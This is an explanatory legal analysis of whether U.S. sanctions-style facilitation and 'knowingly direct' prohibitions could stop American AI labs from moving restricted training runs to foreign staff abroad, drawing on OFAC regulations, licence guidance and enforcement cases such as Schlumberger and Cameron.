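# Facilitation and knowing-direction bans: can they stop U.S. AI labs from training offshore with foreign staff?

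## How a rule on U.S. persons can be avoided with foreign staff

Many American laws on trade and national security bind "U.S. persons", a term that includes citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone physically in the country. These laws apply to U.S. persons anywhere in the world, so an American banker in Dubai may not do business with a sanctioned Iranian bank. But because the laws do not bind anyone else, a firm can sometimes pass the forbidden business to foreign colleagues abroad, who may lawfully do it.

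The U.S. Treasury tries to prevent this in two ways. Its sanctions rules also forbid Americans from "facilitation", which roughly means approving, financing or helping with a foreigner's deal that they could not do themselves. A newer rule, on investment in Chinese technology firms, forbids Americans with decision-making power at a foreign firm from "knowingly directing" it into a deal that the rule would bar them from doing themselves.

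The same problem would come up if the United States barred its AI companies from certain training runs, the long computations that produce a model. A lab could leave the run to a team of foreigners abroad. Whether clauses like the Treasury's could stop this depends first on whom and what U.S. law can reach.

### Place, item and person

A state can attach a rule to the place where something happens, to the thing that moves, or to the person who acts.

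Laws usually apply by place. The American Society of International Law's *Jurisdictional, Preliminary, and Procedural Concerns* (2014), a chapter in a manual for judges, describes this basis for jurisdiction as a country's right to regulate civil and criminal matters within its own borders. A ban on large training runs in the United States would bind an American company, a French company and a visiting student alike. But if a lab moved its computers and engineers to Canada, the ban would no longer apply to them.

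Export controls apply mostly to items. Under *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an item of U.S. origin stays subject to American rules wherever it goes and whoever holds it. So do some foreign products containing controlled American parts, once those parts exceed 10 or 25 per cent of the value, depending on the destination. This is an unusual basis for jurisdiction in international law because, as Voetelink (2022) points out in *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation*, nationality belongs to people and companies, not objects. Voetelink argues that allies mostly tolerate it because foreign buyers agree to the rules when they sign contracts and end-user certificates. If that is right, an item rule is hardest to justify against someone who never signed anything.

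A person-based rule applies because of who acts. International lawyers widely accept such rules, on the reasoning that nationals owe their country obedience even when they are abroad, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this principle as early as 1932. A person-based rule would still bind the American engineers who moved to Canada with their computers to escape a place-based rule. But a lab could avoid it by replacing those engineers with foreign staff.

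Congress could try to bind the foreign replacements too, as it has done in a similar way with secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for dealings that may have no connection with the United States. The "effects doctrine" also lets a country regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Voetelink describes the doctrine as better accepted than it once was but still partly controversial, and secondary sanctions as a recurring source of dispute with the European Union. Enforcement is also mainly territorial. American officers may investigate or make arrests in another country only if that country consents, and the United States may not seize property there to satisfy an American judgment. A foreign team may have no assets or staff in the United States. Much of the appeal of penalising the American who helps is that a domestic lab, meaning an AI developer organised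 under U.S. law, keeps bank accounts, offices and executives within easy reach of a prosecutor.

### Who counts as a U.S. person

The standard definition of a U.S. person, in section 560.314 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2012), covers U.S. citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under the law of the United States or any jurisdiction within it (including their foreign branches), and any person in the United States. Everyone else is a foreign person. The rule on Chinese technology investments, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *U.S. person* (2024), has nearly the same wording but calls everyone else "non-U.S. persons".

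The fourth part matters most for AI labs because they hire internationally. A Canadian engineer on a work visa is a U.S. person while in California but not after returning to Toronto, even with the same employer and job. The definition sets no minimum stay, so on its face a foreign manager who flies to San Francisco for a week of meetings is a U.S. person for that week. An American who moves to Toronto remains a U.S. person while still a citizen, and a Canadian with a green card remains one while still a permanent resident.

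The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of a foreign company with an employee in the United States who is neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The employee is a U.S. person, but the company does not become one merely by employing someone there.

For companies, what counts is where the entity is organised, and ownership is usually beside the point. A London office that is only a branch of a Delaware corporation is legally the corporation itself, and so a U.S. person. A company registered in England is a foreign person even if the same Delaware corporation owns every share of it. The Treasury's examples draw this line between branch and subsidiary, with the qualification that the American parent takes on certain duties for a foreign company it controls. So the legal status of a lab's overseas arm can turn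 on a form that somebody filed at a company registry years earlier. (The individuals in it are another matter: a U.S. citizen on the payroll of the English company is still bound personally.)

Some sanctions programmes do bind foreign subsidiaries, and OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office, gives Iran and North Korea as examples. Under the Iran regulations, a U.S. person owns or controls a foreign entity if that person holds at least half the equity or a majority of the board seats, or otherwise controls the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions. If the entity breaks the rule, its American parent pays the civil penalty. A ban on AI training could copy this approach. It would then cover a lab's wholly owned London subsidiary, but not an independent foreign company that the lab only pays, advises or supplies.

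### The agencies, and the statute behind most sanctions

Three offices administer the relevant rules. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, runs most U.S. sanctions programmes. It publishes the list of people and companies whose assets Americans must freeze, issues licences for exceptions and imposes civil penalties. Its main legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which lets the president block foreign property and forbid transactions after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. IEEPA took over this role from the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917.

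A separate Treasury programme covers American investment in foreign firms, known as outbound investment. President Biden ordered it in August 2023 under IEEPA, and its rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They ban some investments in Chinese firms working on sensitive technologies, including AI, and require investors to notify the Treasury of others. The Treasury does not review each deal, and investors must work out for themselves whether a deal is banned. When the rules came out, the maximum civil penalty was $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The Treasury can also force an investor to unwind a banned deal. In December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the COINS Act, and ordered new regulations.

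The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses, and decides what the export regulations cover and who needs a licence. Most of its rules apply to items, but a few cover certain activities of U.S. persons anywhere in the world that relate to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. The U.S. Department of Justice has told its prosecutors that the export control statutes are "not extraterritorial" because, in its view, they apply only to goods and services leaving the United States and to the conduct of U.S. persons, though foreign governments may disagree.

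All of these programmes concern foreign dealings. A ban on training would fit them less naturally, because it would first prohibit an American company from doing something it now does in the United States.

### Why a training run can move

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, by running data through them on thousands of specialised chips. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model or train it further. Training requires chips, electricity, data, code and skilled staff, but only the data centre that houses the chips is hard to move. The lab does not have to own the data centre, because cloud companies rent out computing. Engineers can operate the machines remotely, so a team in one country can train a model on chips in a second country for a company in a third.

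*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, shows that data centre operators often have their headquarters in another country. It treats the operator's nationality as a legal "hook" that lets the operator's home government claim some say over a facility abroad. A foreign team therefore involves an American company again if it rents from an American cloud company, but not if it rents from a local one.

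U.S. AI labs already have research staff abroad. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that London would become its largest research hub outside the United States. Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) reports that it then had about 30 researchers there, who had contributed to its coding assistant Codex and to GPT-5.2. UKTN's *OpenAI names London as its next major research hub* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its London researchers would "own key components" of its frontier model development. Across all roles, OpenAI's British arm averaged 110 staff in 2025, according to company accounts cited in Ingham's *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (2026). Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, employs around 2,000 people in the UK, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*.

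OpenAI said it chose London for its supply of talent, and nothing suggests that it or Google hired there to get around any rule. The number of foreign persons among their London staff is not public, and some of the staff are presumably American.

Computing abroad is growing too, but more slowly. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a one-gigawatt AI data centre in Abu Dhabi, which will use about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project with American partners under an agreement between the two governments, so it is about as far from evasion as an offshore project can be. The project also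 shows how long such construction takes. In late October 2026 the first 200 megawatts were still only expected to start operating that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. By then the plan had also changed. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single campus with smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named it as a target.

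A lab that wanted to leave the U.S. quickly would probably rent existing computing capacity. Its research staff could move abroad or might already be there.

### The gap, and three ways to help across it

Suppose Congress forbade U.S. persons to train models above a certain size, and did nothing else. A lab in San Francisco has an English subsidiary with forty researchers in London, none of whom are U.S. citizens or green card holders. The San Francisco staff stop work on the lab's next model, and the London researchers train it on chips they rent in Norway from a Norwegian company. No U.S. person has trained the model and none of the work on it since the handover has happened in the United States, so no one has broken the law.

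The arrangement is somewhat inconvenient, since an American researcher on the London team would have to drop out, as would a British one during a visit to California. Congress could add an anti-evasion clause like the one in the Iran regulations, but it may be hard to treat a training run as evasion if the foreign team carrying it out has its own history of building models. Congress could also extend the rule to foreign subsidiaries, but the lab might then spin off the London team or hire a foreign contractor.

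The lab cannot easily stay out of a training run by its foreign staff. Forty researchers in London do not have the money for a large run. They may not have the authority to start one, or the experience to decide what the model should be and when to stop a failing run. They would also lose a lot of time if they had to start without the lab's existing weights and training code. A U.S. person in San Francisco would normally provide all this.

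The three kinds of help to test are money, direction, and the supply of weights or code. The facilitation ban applies most obviously to money and approval, and the ban on knowingly directing applies most obviously to decisions. Weights and code are closer to what export controls traditionally cover, because they cross a border, even if only as files.

Both Treasury clauses depend on an underlying prohibition, meaning a ban on the main conduct. They make it unlawful to help or direct a foreigner only where the foreigner's act would be forbidden to a U.S. person. Without a law against the training run itself, a lab in San Francisco could pay for the London run, plan it and order it to begin without violating either clause.

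## What the sanctions ban on facilitation forbids

The U.S. embargo on Iran bars U.S. persons from most trade with the country, and a separate clause bars them from helping foreigners trade with it. Under that clause (31 C.F.R. § 560.208), a U.S. person may not "approve, finance, facilitate, or guarantee" a foreign person's transaction if the regulations would forbid the same transaction by a U.S. person or inside the United States. Other sanctions programmes have nearly identical clauses, and drafters of a ban on helping with offshore AI training would probably start from them.

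### The people, the verbs and the test

Section 560.208 binds U.S. persons "wherever located", whoever employs them. If a French company wants to sell pumps to an Iranian refinery, the clause does not bind the company, but its American finance director in Lyon may not sign the contract, arrange credit for it or vote for it on the board. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) confirms that the ban also applies to dual U.S.-Iranian citizens anywhere in the world.

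Section 560.208 makes the American's help unlawful even though the French company does not break the section by selling the pumps and may be acting lawfully. This is unusual, because ordinary criminal law generally punishes an accomplice only if somebody else has committed a crime.

The regulations define "property" and "Iran", but none of the four verbs. "Approve", "finance" and "guarantee" are fairly clear. OFAC's examples of what a U.S. person may not do include voting for a deal as a board member and signing its documents. Financing includes lending. In an example from a neighbouring section of the Iran regulations, an American who lends money to a firm in a third country specifically so that it can make goods for sale to Iran is exporting a forbidden service to Iran. Arranging someone else's loan carries the same risk, because the regulations treat brokering as a service. A guarantee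 is a promise to make good if the foreign person fails to pay or perform. Most of the uncertainty is about "facilitate", which covers every other sort of help.

The test in the last part of the clause is whether another section of the regulations would forbid the foreign person's transaction if a U.S. person took the foreigner's place. TURBOFAC's *Prohibited facilitation by United States persons of transactions by foreign persons* (2012), an entry in a commercial database of sanctions law, calls this a "counterfactual analysis" because the transaction being examined is hypothetical.

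Section 560.204 forbids U.S. persons to export goods to Iran, so an American bank may not lend money for a German company's sale of machine tools to an Iranian factory. But OFAC has long allowed U.S. persons to export medicine to Iran under a general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, so an American may help a foreigner sell medicine there if the sale meets the licence's terms. The facilitation clause also applies to goods that have to cross Iran on their way to a third country, so the bank could not finance such a shipment even if no Iranian bought anything.

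The clause depends on the underlying prohibitions, so every exception or licence that OFAC attaches to them also narrows the clause. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size and added a similar clause, a lab in San Francisco could still help its London researchers with any run below that size. The drafters would also have to replace the word "transaction", because a company that trains a model with its own staff on its own chips may not be transacting with anybody.

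### Civil liability without intent

Section 560.208 does not contain the word "knowingly" or anything like it, though other sections of the Iran regulations do. For example, a U.S. person who sells goods to a buyer in a third country breaks section 560.204 only if they know, or have reason to know, that the goods are meant for Iran. *Sanctions* (Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues, 2024) explains that OFAC's regulations impose strict liability, so the office can bring an enforcement action without proving fault or intent.

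If an American controller in Houston signs off forty invoices for a foreign subsidiary in one afternoon and does not notice that one of the customers is in Tehran, the controller has, on the face of the clause, approved a forbidden deal. OFAC may impose a civil penalty, though what the company knew affects how large a penalty it seeks. Criminal punishment, which can include prison, requires a wilful breach. OFAC also publishes civil findings, and the law firm Wiggin and Dana (2020) warns that a published finding can put a company in breach of its banking contracts and count against it when it bids for government work.

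Under strict liability, Americans can be penalized for facilitating a forbidden transaction even if they didn't know what their help was for. Under an AI clause with the same rule, an American bank that lent to a foreign developer without asking what the money was for could owe a penalty if the loan paid for a forbidden training run. Banks would start asking, which is presumably part of the purpose. But the rule would also apply to a supplier whom the foreign developer had deceived, and Congress might not want that. The Treasury's outbound investment rule requires knowledge instead.

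### From controlled companies to any foreign person

The clause started as a narrow provision about oil. An order of March 1995, reproduced in vLex's *Prohibiting Certain Transactions*, barred U.S. persons from contracting to take on overall management of oil development in Iran or to finance it. It also barred them from approving such contracts by entities they owned or controlled. The clause's other three verbs did not yet apply to what controlled companies did.

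Two months later President Clinton (1995), in *Prohibiting Certain Transactions With Respect to Iran*, extended the embargo to most trade and investment. The new order banned "approval or facilitation" of a forbidden deal, but again only when a U.S. person owned or controlled the company doing the deal. An American oil company could not help its English subsidiary buy Iranian crude. This clause did not cover help to an independent English trader, although other parts of the order might.

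The version still in force dates from August 1997, when Clinton (1997), in *Prohibiting Certain Transactions With Respect to Iran*, dropped the ownership condition and banned the approval, financing, facilitation or guarantee of a transaction by any foreign person. He presented the order as a clarification of the earlier ones, but it widened this clause considerably. In a message on the new order, published in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, Clinton (1997) wrote that the ban meant "all direct or indirect involvement" in trade or investment with Iran, wherever it occurred.

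OFAC copied the clause into section 560.208 in April 1999. It did not ask for public comment because, according to its *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (1999), the rules concerned foreign affairs. The wording has not changed since.

An AI lab could escape a clause like the 1995 version by spinning off its London team or hiring a foreign contractor. Neither step would work under a clause like the 1997 version, because the lab would still be a U.S. person helping a foreign one.

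Section 560.215, the Iran rule that binds foreign subsidiaries directly, came only later, in December 2012. The facilitation clause is still the main restraint on Americans who help foreign companies that no U.S. person owns or controls.

### What counts as helping

The fullest official account of "facilitation" comes from the now-defunct regulations for the former U.S. embargo on Sudan. Section 538.407 of those regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Facilitation by a United States person* (2017), explained how OFAC interpreted the word. Without a licence, a U.S. person could not take any action that "assists or supports" trading activity with Sudan by any person.

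Section 538.407 exempted only activity "of a purely clerical or reporting nature" that did not further trade or financial transactions with Sudan. A U.S. person could report on the results of a subsidiary's trade with Sudan, but financing or insuring that trade was facilitation, and so was giving a warranty on goods the subsidiary sold to the Sudanese government. Read literally, the exemption did not cover a typist who copied out a sales contract, because the contract furthered the sale even though the typing was clerical.

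OFAC also told American parent companies that, to avoid liability, they had to ensure their foreign subsidiaries acted independently of any U.S. person in everything to do with Sudanese trade, including business and legal planning, decision making, the designing, ordering and transporting of goods, and financial and insurance risks. A domestic lab normally handles most of the equivalents for a foreign research team. It decides which model to build, designs much of it, orders the computing and bears the loss if the run fails. If OFAC's standard for Sudan applied to a training run, the forty researchers in London would have to handle all of this themselves.

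The Sudan text's current authority is disputed. It was removed from the Code in 2018 with the rest of the Sudan regulations. TURBOFAC's *Facilitation by a United States person* still ranks it among the most detailed explanations OFAC has given, and reports that OFAC's chief counsel told the legal scholar Terence Lau that the provision reflected the office's view of facilitation in all its programmes. But the Iran regulations open with a warning that OFAC may interpret similar language differently in different programmes, because the foreign policy circumstances differ. A company that relied on the clerical exception in an Iran case would have a good argument but no guarantee that OFAC would accept it. The broad part of the text is probably safer to rely on, since OFAC is unlikely to read "facilitate" more narrowly for Iran than it did for Sudan.

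### Programmes with a narrower clause, or none

The North Korea clause (*Prohibited facilitation*, section 510.211 in the Code of Federal Regulations) uses the same four verbs as the Iran clause and the same test of whether the foreign person's deal would be illegal if a U.S. person did it. But it applies only to deals that would break one of three listed sections of the North Korea regulations, whereas the Iran clause covers anything that the Iran regulations forbid. The clause in the Russia-related regulations (*Prohibited facilitation*, section 589.215 in the Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) is also limited to three listed sections. These make up the embargo on Crimea, so the clause does not cover help with a foreign person's dealings in Moscow.

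TURBOFAC describes the limits in the North Korea clause as a quirk of the executive orders behind it. Even if that is right, they show that Congress could attach a facilitation clause to only some duties. For instance, it might ban help with a forbidden training run but not with a run that a foreign developer had merely failed to report.

Many sanctions programmes target only the people and companies on OFAC's list, not a whole country, and these programmes often have no facilitation clause. OFAC reaches much of the same conduct by treating help as a service. In the terrorism sanctions, for example, section 594.406 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Provision of services* (2016), extends the ban on dealing with a listed person's property to services that a U.S. person performs on that person's behalf or for that person's benefit. A U.S. manager who helps a Turkish subsidiary sell trucks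 to a listed terrorist financier has arguably performed such a service. OFAC can then penalise the manager for breaking the main ban, without having to ask whether a U.S. person could have made the sale in the subsidiary's place.

At the end of its *Guidance on the Provision of Certain Services* (2017), OFAC also asserted a general rule that U.S. persons may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a foreign person's transaction if any of OFAC's sanctions regulations would forbid a U.S. person to carry it out. According to TURBOFAC, the guidance confirmed an "implicit" ban that lawyers had presumed for some time. But guidance has less legal force than a regulation, and the legal basis for the general rule is less obvious where the help does not benefit any sanctioned person.

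Offshore training would be a case of that kind. Neither the London team nor the Norwegian company that rents it chips is on any list, and the government would object to the training rather than to either party. So OFAC's service route would not help unless a statute banned services to the training run itself, and if Congress were passing such a ban, it might as well write a facilitation clause.

### Legal advice, shared systems, payroll and a subsidiary's results

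For about two and a half years, the Iran sanctions created a situation close to the one in London. After the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, OFAC issued *General License H*, which let foreign subsidiaries of American companies trade with Iran from January 2016. Their parents still could not, and the ban on facilitation stayed in force, so OFAC had to explain how much a parent could do for a subsidiary that was lawfully trading with Iran. OFAC revoked the licence in June 2018, but its explanations are still the best evidence of how it views everyday contact within a company.

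The licence specifically permitted senior Americans to take part in the initial decision to enter the Iranian market and in rewriting company procedures to allow it. After that, U.S. persons could not be involved in the subsidiary's "Iran-related day-to-day operations", as OFAC put it.

The licence also let a parent company give its subsidiaries access to any "automated and globally integrated" system for computing, accounting, email or telecommunications. It listed this among activities that the Iran regulations would otherwise prohibit, so in OFAC's view an American company without a licence might break the law by letting a foreign subsidiary send emails about an Iranian sale through the company's usual server. Mondaq's practitioner article *US Agencies Caution Foreign-Based Persons on Extraterritorial Reach of US Sanctions* likewise describes facilitation as including everything from "passive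 information technology" services to active involvement.

OFAC explained "automated" with the example of a foreign employee in Dubai who used the company's business software, running on a server in the United States, to create a purchase order. The process was automated if nobody in the United States had to do anything to produce the order. If someone there had to type in data or process a customer record first, it was not automated and the licence did not cover it. A system was "globally integrated" if the whole company used it, so a sales database open to all of the company's foreign offices qualified, but one reserved for the parent did not. American technicians could maintain the systems, including in an emergency.

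A modern AI lab relies on shared systems such as a code repository, software that assigns jobs to chips, and dashboards that track a run. An AI clause that followed OFAC's approach would cover these systems unless the drafters added an exception. An exception for automated systems would permit a good deal, because much of a training run happens without human intervention and AI agents now do some of the work engineers used to do. OFAC's distinction rests on the assumption that a system contributes little without human involvement, which was reasonable for purchase orders in 2016 but is less so for AI training.

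Legal advice caused trouble for a different reason. A company whose lawyer says a sale to Iran is lawful may well treat the answer as permission to go ahead, so the lawyer could be seen as approving the sale. Export Law Blog describes how lawyers used to word their advice to foreign clients so that nobody could characterise it as approval. This worked better for outside lawyers than for a company's own. ACC Docket's *The OFAC/Export Control Evasion and Facilitation Prohibitions*, written for corporate lawyers, is subtitled "A Trap for Unwary In-house Counsel".

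In January 2017, OFAC settled most questions about what legal advice U.S. persons may give foreign companies. A U.S. person, whether an outside lawyer or an employee, may explain the sanctions rules to a foreign company and give an opinion on whether a particular transaction is lawful, even if the adviser could not legally take part in it. The adviser may do research and ask which currency the parties will use, who the counterparty is and whether any U.S. person is involved. This permission does not cover advice to people on the sanctions list. The adviser may address only the legal question and may not vote for the deal or sign its documents.

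By analogy, a lab's lawyer in San Francisco could tell the London team that U.S. law allowed it to train the model as long as no U.S. person helped. That advice would help the team, but probably no workable rule could forbid it, since foreign companies cannot comply with American law if nobody may explain it to them.

None of these documents deals with payroll, so the answer has to be inferred from their general statements. The Sudan exception seems to cover an American clerk who runs the monthly payroll for every office of a multinational, because that work is clerical and furthers no particular deal. But if the parent hires ten people in Dubai solely to serve Iranian customers and pays their salaries from the United States, it is financing the business, even if a clerk processes the payments. The Dubai example also suggests that OFAC does not excuse data entry just because it is routine.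 Even the generous 2016 licence did not cover using shared systems to move money through an American bank. On this reasoning, a domestic lab that paid the London researchers while they worked on a forbidden run would be financing the run, and would have difficulty defending the payments as clerical.

The exception clearly covers part of a parent's review of its subsidiary's results. The subsidiary may report its Iranian or Sudanese sales to head office, where the parent may read the figures and an accountant may include them in the group's accounts. But if head office replies that sales in the region are disappointing and should double next year, it has joined in the business planning that the Sudan provision bars it from. Under the same exception, a lab in San Francisco could presumably receive a monthly report on the London run, but it could not reply that the learning rate looked too high.

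### Lau's objection

Lau objects, in an article whose subtitle refers to the "troubling implications" of prohibiting approval and facilitation, that the ban gives parent companies no clear limit. The objection has considerable merit. Directors are expected to supervise subsidiaries under company law, but can be penalised under sanctions law for supervising the wrong transaction. The regulations do not define "facilitate", their examples (among them changing company procedures and passing business to foreigners) are only illustrations, and good faith is no defence to civil liability. Suppose a parent approves a subsidiary's annual budget, and two per cent of the expected revenue comes from Iran. The Sudan provision suggests that the parent has at least taken part in business planning, but the Iran regulations do not settle whether it has approved the Iranian sales.

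OFAC has responded piecemeal. Its chief counsel pointed Lau to the Sudan provision, and the 2016 answers dealt with shared systems under a licence. Neither the provision nor the licence is still in force. OFAC issued the 2017 guidance in response to "numerous inquiries", many from foreign companies, and it helps lawyers and compliance officers far more than it helps managers. OFAC added that the guidance "does not describe every allowable service". It has still not settled how the ban applies to budgets, staffing, performance targets and general management.

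OFAC may have good reason to leave the limits of facilitation vague. If it published an exact limit, companies could assist foreign transactions right up to it, and some would design their foreign operations around it. When the limit is vague and liability is strict, a cautious company keeps well away. That suits a regulator that wants as little American involvement as possible, and it would suit a government that wanted to cut off an offshore training team from its parent company.

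A facilitation ban would also cover help that the government might want to allow. An American safety researcher who showed the London team how to test its model for dangerous abilities would, in OFAC's words for Sudan, be assisting or supporting the run. A lab's lawyers would probably tell the researcher to stop. Sanctions regulators rarely face this problem, because they usually have no reason to want Americans to make a forbidden sale safer. An AI regulator would have to write an exception to allow this kind of safety help.

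A company that wants to know whether the ban currently covers its conduct can apply to OFAC for a licence or study the cases in which OFAC has imposed penalties.

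## How facilitation has been proved and punished

For Iran, applying for a licence has become a poor way to find out what counts as facilitation, which leaves past cases as the guide. On 10 September 2026 OFAC began presuming that it would refuse requests for specific licences, with a few exceptions such as a risk to life, according to its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026). Nearly all the cases below ended in settlements, in which a company or person pays and no court decides whether they broke the law, so OFAC writes of "apparent violations". The main exception is a criminal case against part of Schlumberger, an oilfield services group, which also gives the fullest picture of facilitation inside a company.

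### Schlumberger's managers in Texas

Schlumberger worked in Iran and Sudan through foreign subsidiaries, which the sanctions of the time generally permitted if no U.S. person took part. But its Drilling & Measurements business segment managed drilling tools worldwide from its headquarters in Sugar Land, Texas. The Justice Department's *Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings Ltd. Agrees to Plead Guilty* describes what Texas staff did for the Iranian and Sudanese operations between early 2004 and June 2010.

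The clearest form of facilitation was approving spending. When an oilfield needed new tools, its staff filed a request in an automated system. The segment's Global Asset Manager, a U.S. person in the United States, had to approve each request before one of three manufacturing centres would make the tools. This rule applied to every country, so the manager routinely approved spending for Iran and Sudan.

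Staff outside the United States evidently knew that this was a problem. When they emailed the manager to justify requests, they called Iran "Northern Gulf" and Sudan "South Egypt". Orders normally carried a code for the country that placed them, but for Iran and Sudan staff entered "BGM", the code for a bonded warehouse in the United Arab Emirates.

Headquarters staff also made business decisions about Iran and Sudan. These included directing the transfer of equipment to those countries from projects elsewhere, according to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for August 7, 2015* (2015). They also gave technical help. When a drilling tool failed, field staff described the fault in another automated system, which passed the query to an expert, sometimes in the United States. Because a person wrote the answer, even OFAC's generous 2016 licence for shared systems would probably not have covered this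 help.

In March 2015 the Justice Department charged Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings, whose subsidiaries did the work, with one count of conspiring to violate IEEPA by wilfully facilitating illegal transactions and trading with Iran and Sudan. The company pleaded guilty, forfeited $77.6 million, paid a fine of twice that amount, and went on probation for three years. The Justice Department's *Federal Court Issues Written Judgment Accepting Guilty Plea of Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings* calls this the first conviction of a company for facilitating IEEPA violations. OFAC then issued a formal finding that the company had broken the facilitation clause and several other sections, but added no penalty because the criminal one was so large.

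The company was incorporated in the British Virgin Islands, and some of its staff in Texas were foreign citizens. Neither fact protected it, because anyone in the United States is a U.S. person. The law firm Steptoe concludes in *Schlumberger Settlement Lessons Learned* that help from people in the United States can make a foreign company liable even if it has no direct presence in the country. A lab that reincorporated abroad but kept its managers in San Francisco would therefore gain little.

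AI labs could easily repeat the spending mistake, because they ration computing among their teams and somebody has to approve the large requests. If a manager in San Francisco had to approve the London researchers' chips, that manager would be in the same position as the Global Asset Manager in Texas, and would approve a forbidden run simply by doing the job. To avoid this, the lab would have to take London out of its normal budget process before the run began.

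### Approving contracts and passing on orders

Cameron International, a Houston supplier to the oil and gas industry, had the same problem with far fewer approvals. A 2014 sanctions directive barred U.S. persons from supplying goods, services or technology for Arctic offshore oil projects involving certain Russian companies. Cameron's Romanian subsidiary sold equipment to one of them, Gazprom-Neft Shelf, for a platform in the Russian Arctic. OFAC (2021) found that four U.S.-person managers at Cameron (a division president, two vice-presidents of finance and a senior manager) approved five of the subsidiary's contracts between July 2015 and November 2016. Cameron paid $1,423,766.

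The Romanian staff had emailed the managers because Cameron's procedures required approval for contracts above certain values or on unusual terms. Their requests mentioned the Arctic destination. Cameron screened Russian business, and its staff had to complete a compliance form at the quotation, purchase order, sales order and delivery stages. But nothing on the form indicated that an American's involvement in a foreign subsidiary's deal could itself be forbidden.

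OFAC treated each approval in this case as a service that the American managers had supplied to the Arctic project, rather than using a facilitation clause. It said that such an approval could be a violation even if the manager was outside the United States. An AI statute that banned "services" to a forbidden training run might therefore cover a manager's approval even if it didn't mention approvals, though Congress would be wise to mention them.

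Schlumberger bought Cameron in April 2016. The managers approved three of the five contracts after that date, while Schlumberger Oilfield Holdings was still on probation for the Iran and Sudan case. Schlumberger found the approvals while reviewing the new business. It then drew up a list of employees who had to stay out of Russian work (recusal) and set its systems to block any order with a Russian buyer or destination until someone reviewed it.

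On the day of the Cameron settlement, OFAC also announced one with Schlumberger Rod Lift, a Texas company that had belonged to the same group. OFAC (2021) said the company had facilitated one shipment from a Schlumberger subsidiary in Canada to a joint venture in China, for delivery to Sudan. The company paid $160,000 to settle, so even an isolated violation can lead to a payment.

An American company can also facilitate a deal by referring it to someone else. Communications and Power Industries, a California manufacturer, had an American subsidiary with a Swiss branch. Because it was a branch, the Swiss office was a U.S. person and could not sell to Iran. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for September 6, 2013* (2013) records that the branch sold X-ray generators to a buyer in Tehran 30 times between 2006 and 2010. The branch also referred an order from Tehran for one more generator and an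 imaging workstation to the group's Canadian affiliate. It directed the affiliate to make four shipments to Turkey at the request of an entity in Tehran.

The company itself reported all this to OFAC and paid $346,530. TURBOFAC's *Notable Selected Examples Illustrating the Operation of the Facilitation Concept* uses the case to illustrate "referral" of forbidden business to an offshore subsidiary. By the same logic, a lab that could not lawfully train a very large model for a customer could not refer the customer to its London team either. But the Swiss branch's direct sales made up most of the case, and OFAC did not set a separate penalty for the referral, so it is hard to tell from this settlement what a company would pay for a referral alone.

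### Causing an American to break the rules

The facilitation clause penalises Americans who help foreigners. Section 1705 of IEEPA also makes it unlawful for any person, American or not, to "cause a violation" of sanctions. A foreign company that draws an American into a prohibited deal can therefore owe a penalty, even if the American did not know what was happening.

OFAC used this against CSE TransTel, a telecommunications company in Singapore, and its parent, CSE Global. TransTel had contracts to install equipment for energy projects in Iran, and it paid its suppliers in U.S. dollars from an account at a bank in Singapore. Banks settled these payments through the United States, as they usually do with international dollar payments. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for July 27, 2017* (2017) lists 104 transfers between June 2012 and March 2013, worth about $11.1 million, none of which mentioned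 Iran. OFAC's theory was that TransTel had caused at least six financial institutions to export financial services from the United States to Iran. TransTel agreed to pay $12,027,066.

According to the law firm Akin Gump's *OFAC Pushes New Limits on Jurisdiction*, OFAC had previously penalised the foreign bank in cases like this, and had never penalised a foreign company outside the financial sector whose only link to the United States was payment in dollars. TransTel settled, so no court ruled on the theory in that case.

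OFAC has since applied it on a far larger scale. In May 2026 Adani Enterprises, an Indian conglomerate, agreed to pay $275 million over liquefied petroleum gas it had bought from a trader in Dubai. The trader said the gas came from Oman and Iraq, but it came from Iran. OFAC (2026) said Adani had recklessly ignored warning signs and had caused U.S. financial institutions to process 32 payments for Iranian goods. It did not accuse Adani of knowing that the gas was Iranian.

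Adani bought 35 cargoes, but for three of them the payments either never went through or were entirely in Emirati dirhams, and OFAC did not count them. The main weakness of the causing theory is that it depends on a violation by someone U.S. law already binds, and a foreign buyer who pays in another currency through foreign banks may not involve any such person.

For offshore training, the theory would work best alongside a ban on financing. If American banks could not finance a forbidden run, and processing a payment counted as financing, a London company that paid for its Norwegian chips in dollars could be liable for causing its bank's violation. It could avoid this by paying in kroner. A foreign team that got technical help from an engineer in San Francisco by lying about what the help was for would find liability harder to avoid, because the engineer would be harder to replace than the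 currency.

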